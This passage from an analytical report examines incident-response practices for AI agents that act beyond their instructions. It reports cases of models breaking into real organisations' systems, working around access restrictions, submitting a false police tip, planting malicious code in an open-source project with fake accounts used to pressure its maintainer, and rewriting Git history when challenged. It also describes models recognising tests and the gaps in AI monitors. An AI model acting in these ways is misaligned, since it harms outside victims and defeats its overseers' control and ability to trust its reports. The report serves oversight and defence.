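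Weak statistics can still spread quickly. In February 2026, Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Better statistics can only partly make up for missing data. California can calculate crashes per mile because it requires companies that test on its roads to report their miles. None of the AI reporting laws in the previous section requires a developer to publish how often, or for what purposes, people use its model.

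## Incidents caused by AI agents acting beyond their instructions

In most incidents so far, either someone attacked an AI system or people acted on its bad answers, but an agent can also cause an incident by doing something nobody asked for. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations in the summer of 2026. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

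Cybersecurity and safety-engineering methods fit these incidents badly because responders have to contain the same system that is taking the actions. Cybersecurity teams expect an outside intruder who has to steal a password, but an agent starts inside, with an account and tools that its operator gave it. Safety engineers expect a passive machine, such as a factory press that stays stopped after a light-beam sensor halts it, but an agent that can't finish its task one way may try another.

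The organisation running an AI agent can usually switch it off and read a record of what it did, which gives responders an advantage over the victims of an ordinary break-in.

### What "uninstructed" means

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten key practices for such events. Their definition of a control incident has these parts:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
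- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to set the limits of the task or to ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit.

The word "implicit" matters because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Suppose a company asks an agent to find cheap flights, and the agent logs in to a travel agency's staff system with a password it found online. The company never told the agent not to do this, but the agent has clearly gone beyond its task.

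The definition doesn't require harm, unlike NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A control near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. The wrong doses in the hospital case would be neither an incident nor a near miss under this definition, because the assistant made errors within its assigned task and didn't go beyond it.

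If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They do the same when a model acts on a deliberately built-in backdoor. Distinguishing instructed from uninstructed actions is useful for repairs, since a planted instruction points to an attacker and a gap in the filters, while an uninstructed action points to the agent's training, task or permissions. The distinction is much less useful in the first hours of an incident, when the operator can't yet rule out a hidden instruction in the documents the agent read.

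The definition also leaves unclear how to classify instructions from some people. For example, a user who tells a deployed agent to get past a newspaper's paywall is not the operator, and may not be an adversary in any ordinary sense.

The agencies contrast their definition of a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent can also cause a control incident without a security breach, by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or spending money without permission.

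NSA (2026) gives a looser description in its press release, which refers to significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A team working from the press release might ignore an agent that switched off its own monitoring inside the laboratory and did nothing else. The full definition covers that event, which a developer would badly want to know about.

### Who should follow the practices

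The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they especially concern models not yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards. Testers often remove safeguards because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to do so.

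The NSA urges all organisations that use AI systems to adopt the advice, particularly those defending national security systems and military suppliers. Much of it, such as watching for unauthorised copies of a model's weights, would be excessive for a company that uses one agent to answer customers' emails.

### Ten practices in five stages

The agencies built the practices on the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and SP 800-61. The table gives the main CSF outcome or category for each practice, and what agents add to it.

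| Stage and practice | In the CSF | What agents add |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** 1. Technical controls | Limited access rights (PR.AA-05), protected networks (PR.IR-01), containment (RS.MI-01) | Written limits on the agent's task; control over agents' messages to each other |
| **Prepare** 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Incidents sorted by priority (RS.MA-03), lessons from exercises (ID.IM-02) | Severity scores for control incidents and near misses |
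| **Detect** 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Continuous monitoring (DE.CM) | The suspicious activity comes from an authorised account |
| **Detect** 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Lessons from security tests (ID.IM-02) | The monitor is often an AI model too, and the agent may interfere with it |
| **Respond** 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Incident analysis (RS.AN) | Prompts, written reasoning and tool calls |
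| **Respond** 6. Mitigate and shut down | Incident mitigation (RS.MI) | The agent may have left copies, messages or other agents running |
| **Recover** 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Recovery plan (RC.RP) | A clean backup doesn't help if the original model was the problem |
| **Report** 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Response communication (RS.CO) | The organisation giving notice also ran the system that caused the damage |
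| **Report** 9. Notify government | Response communication (RS.CO) | Existing legal duties often don't clearly apply |
| **Report** 10. Share information publicly | Recovery communication (RC.CO) | Other developers can search their own records for the same behaviour |

Much of the first practice, preparation, is ordinary security. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, running it on temporary machines used for one job, and limiting its connections to a short list of approved addresses. They also want operators to assume that agents will "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations. A capable agent in a test of hacking skills looks for such mistakes the whole time, whereas a company can sometimes leave a badly configured server online for weeks without trouble because no attacker happens to look at it.

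Other recommendations have no real equivalent in older guidance. Operators should look for places where an agent could copy a model's weights, run a model unmonitored or exchange messages with other agents. The 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki suggest that operators should check outside websites too. Operators should also tell the agent clearly its task and its limits. This is the only one of the ten recommendations under practice 1 for which the agencies cite no existing standard, which makes sense because defenders don't give intruders instructions.

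A control policy should set out in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and software should enforce it. People and AI systems should both try to defeat these controls before anyone relies on them. The agencies would allow AI systems to do this only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems, because a test could otherwise cause the kind of incident the controls are meant to prevent.

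Under practice 2, organisations should write their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, run drills, and open a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The agencies list severity scoring as future work, so for now each developer will have to create its own scale, and two laboratories could easily give the same event different scores.

The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. A response firm knows how to preserve evidence and remove an intruder, but it may never have read an agent's transcript, so a serious case probably needs both a response firm and a research group.

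Security monitoring mostly looks for intruders. An AI agent is authorised to be in the system and has valid logins, so detecting an incident means judging whether each action fits the agent's task. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because of the volume of data. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying on AI alone, and experts favour a mixture of human oversight, technical controls and AI.

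The concern about the monitors has some support. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). In a review of Anthropic's risk report the same month, it judged Anthropic's monitoring to be probably weaker than public evidence suggested. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

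Operators can often stop an agent by ending its process, which is easier than removing an intruder. Checking what the agent left behind is harder than stopping it, because it may have created accounts on other sites or started a program that is still running. Responders therefore need the complete record of its tool calls before they can say the incident is over.

As with other model faults, restoring a clean copy may not help, because the original model in the same environment may well do the same thing again. Practice 7 therefore concerns the containment around the agent, which the operator can test and improve more quickly than the model. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. This puts the decision at a higher level than CoSAI's table of roles does. Involving executives suits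 restarts better than emergency stops.

The best evidence for the last practice comes from before the agencies wrote it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Without OpenAI's announcement, these incidents might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

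### Malicious code for a stranger's project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The institute says the attempt caused no harm.

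*Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model's backdoor attempt lasted 34 hours, so someone checking on the test once a day could have seen it in progress. When challenged, the model also rewrote Git history, the record of changes to the code. Investigators therefore need a separate log that the agent couldn't reach.

The institute's incident number, INC-2026-07-28-01, suggests that staff opened the case on 28 July. The incident was public by 5 August, when *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations in the institute's tests. If 28 July is the right date, the institute published the case about a week after opening it, which is quick for any field. Its incident report also set out immediate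 steps, and the institute later improved the security, isolation and monitoring of its test environments.

The test ran with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The institute controlled the environment and Anthropic had trained the model, so neither could have fully explained the incident alone. Both investigated, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

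The institute's researchers replayed the test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

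These findings weaken the case for relying on written limits. In the replays, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Operators should still write clear instructions, which takes almost no effort, but the network controls have to work even if the agent ignores the instructions.

A transcript in which the model writes "this is only a simulation" also complicates the investigation, because it looks like an honest misunderstanding and a busy team might close the case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat the bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to be treating the situation as a simulation.

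It is also harder to check whether a repair has worked. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. Three thousand clean trials are reassuring about a dosing assistant, which cannot act differently in a trial, but they may reveal less about how an agent that can recognise a test would act outside one.

### Seven months in the logs

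Anthropic took much longer to find its own incidents. It found the three it announced on 30 July by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. To disclose quickly, it had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed some. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

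*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found no further case as serious. At five minutes per transcript, the same review would have taken nearly 400 people a year. That workload helps explain why companies use AI for this job, but here a Claude model was looking for misconduct by other Claude models, and an earlier AI search had missed one of the four cases.

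All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The operators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected to the real internet. Treating the cases as control incidents seems the better reading of the agencies' definition, although the fit is awkward. Nobody had asked Claude to attack those organisations, and the agencies specifically mention agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error. One could argue that the attacks were instructed, because the operator had asked for hacking and had given the agent false information about where it was. But that reading would let an operator avoid the label by making a mistake of its own.

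### A false tip about an unsolved murder

On 9 October 2026, a week before the agencies published their practices, Anthropic described a larger set of milder events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
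- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It got around the limits of its tool for reading web pages.

In most cases Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

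The press identified one of them. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| | AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Anthropic, January break-in | Anthropic, police tip |
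|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 2026, over 34 hours | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Detection | July, probably by the 28th | August | Within about two months |
| Containment | Immediate steps by early August; stronger isolation and monitoring later | Too late for that run | Too late for the tip; live internet access off for all internal evaluations by 9 October |
| Notice to those affected | Presumably before publication | By 9 September | About two months after the event |
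| Publication | By 5 August; analysis on 23 October | 9 September | 9 October |

In both Anthropic cases in the table, the agent had finished long before anyone noticed, so being able to shut it down (practice 6) would have made no difference. Monitoring (practice 3) might have caught the agent in time to stop it.

Anthropic and the police can both be right about the tip. It did little harm because of how the police handled it, and Anthropic's own controls played no part. A detective who believed a false tip could question an innocent person well within two months. Nuclear inspectors judge near misses by how much protection was left, and by that standard the case is more serious than its effects suggest.

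The complaint also covers two delays, one in finding the tip and one in reporting it. If Anthropic found the tip in September and called the police the next day, it needs better monitoring, but if it found the tip in July and spent weeks deciding what to say, it needs a rule about when to report. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery, as in several security laws, would fix only the reporting delay. US state laws on frontier AI probably required no report in any case.

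Anthropic's main response is to cut off live internet access until it has checked its security and monitoring. Such broad containment makes sense when the cause is unclear, but it can't last, because many useful agents have to use the web. Anthropic also concluded that it could probably have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits clearly in the task, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). Anthropic adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on classifiers that check the agent's actions.

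This fits the agencies' advice on written limits better than the British replays do. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent filling in a form may not realise that the form is real, but it can be told so in a sentence. In the institute's replays, the model attacked even when it was given that sentence.

### What the police and the maintainer were supposed to do

An AI test can involve outside systems, such as a retired police website or an unpaid programmer's project, without their owners knowing. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December), Parnes (2026) argues that the NIST practices serve developers and leave victims "dangerously exposed", without a procedure of their own.

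The text of the practices mostly supports this. Practice 8 covers coordinating with affected parties, and practice 2 asks for a reporting channel for them, but both are tasks for the organisation that runs the agent. If that organisation hasn't noticed the incident, as Anthropic hadn't for some time, it can't begin any of practice 8. NIST's plans for future work, announced in November, mention the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but a police force that receives a false tip doesn't belong to any of these groups.

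The existing guidance for victims, which the agencies could point to, works best for a company with a security team. For Hugging Face, the July attack was a break-in, and SP 800-61 applies whether the intruder is a person or an agent. The guidance is less useful to a software maintainer who may be working alone in the evenings. It hardly helps the police, whose case involved no breach, since anyone may fill in a public form.

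Victims of a control incident also have an unusual opportunity. After an ordinary attack, they can't phone the attacker and ask for a list of everything he did. Here the developer or tester probably has one. A procedure for the affected side could be short:

1. Keep the messages, files, account names and times, even if the event looks like spam.
2. Send them to one public contact point, because the victim usually can't tell which company's agent was responsible, or whether it was an agent at all.
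3. The contact point asks developers and testers to search their records for the victim's web address.
4. Whoever finds a match sends the victim a full list of the agent's actions, including any accounts or files it left behind.
5. The victim confirms what it has removed, and the developer pays for any substantial clean-up.

CISA would be a natural contact point in the United States, since it already receives reports of cyberattacks. Searching for a web address is much easier than searching for misconduct in general, so a report from the police in July could have led Anthropic to the transcript within days. But the police had no reason to think that one false tip among many came from an AI laboratory, and a scheme that relies on victims to notice an AI agent's involvement would miss most cases like it. It would help if agents identified themselves to the websites they use, though a misbehaving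 agent might not do so.

Developers may also dislike the fourth step because a victim's lawyer can use a full list of the agent's actions. But a victim who was only the target of an AI test has a stronger claim to that list than a competitor or a journalist does, and the developer can remove details that would help others repeat the attack.

### The first 72 hours

The practices offer little guidance on who should judge an incident while the facts are still unclear. One early-stage proposal, whose author has asked for criticism, divides that work over the first three days.

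In the first hours, the laboratory secures its logs, records the model version and, where possible, pauses access to the model. It keeps its observations separate from its interpretations. An independent evaluator gets secure access to the same evidence because, although the laboratory knows the most, it has commercial reasons to settle quickly on a reassuring explanation. The laboratory then writes a preliminary report that ranks the competing explanations, gives a level of confidence for each and records any disagreement among the investigators.

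Next, government officials decide whether to halt the model, warn other laboratories or contact foreign governments. Technical experts advise them but don't decide which trade-offs society should accept. Rumours are likely by the third day, so the public is told whether access is paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update. Details that would let someone copy the behaviour go only to people who need them.

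Ranking the explanations is the most useful part, and any laboratory could start doing it immediately. In the British case, an early report might have ranked "the model believed that its targets were simulated" first, with low confidence, and the later replays would have shown why the low confidence was justified. The independent evaluator is harder to arrange. Clearing an outsider to see a laboratory's most sensitive systems takes time, so the contracts and access would have to be in place before the incident.

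The proposal is weaker on informing the people affected. Officials would decide whether to give the maintainers of attacked software the technical details, along with much larger questions such as whether to shut down a model. But a maintainer who has malicious code waiting for approval needs to know within the hour, and the laboratory can tell them without asking permission.

The 72-hour limit also needs a defined starting point. Anthropic would have missed it by about two months in Philadelphia and by seven in the January case if the period began when the agent acted. But if the period begins when someone notices the action, a laboratory with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still leave its victims uninformed for most of a year.
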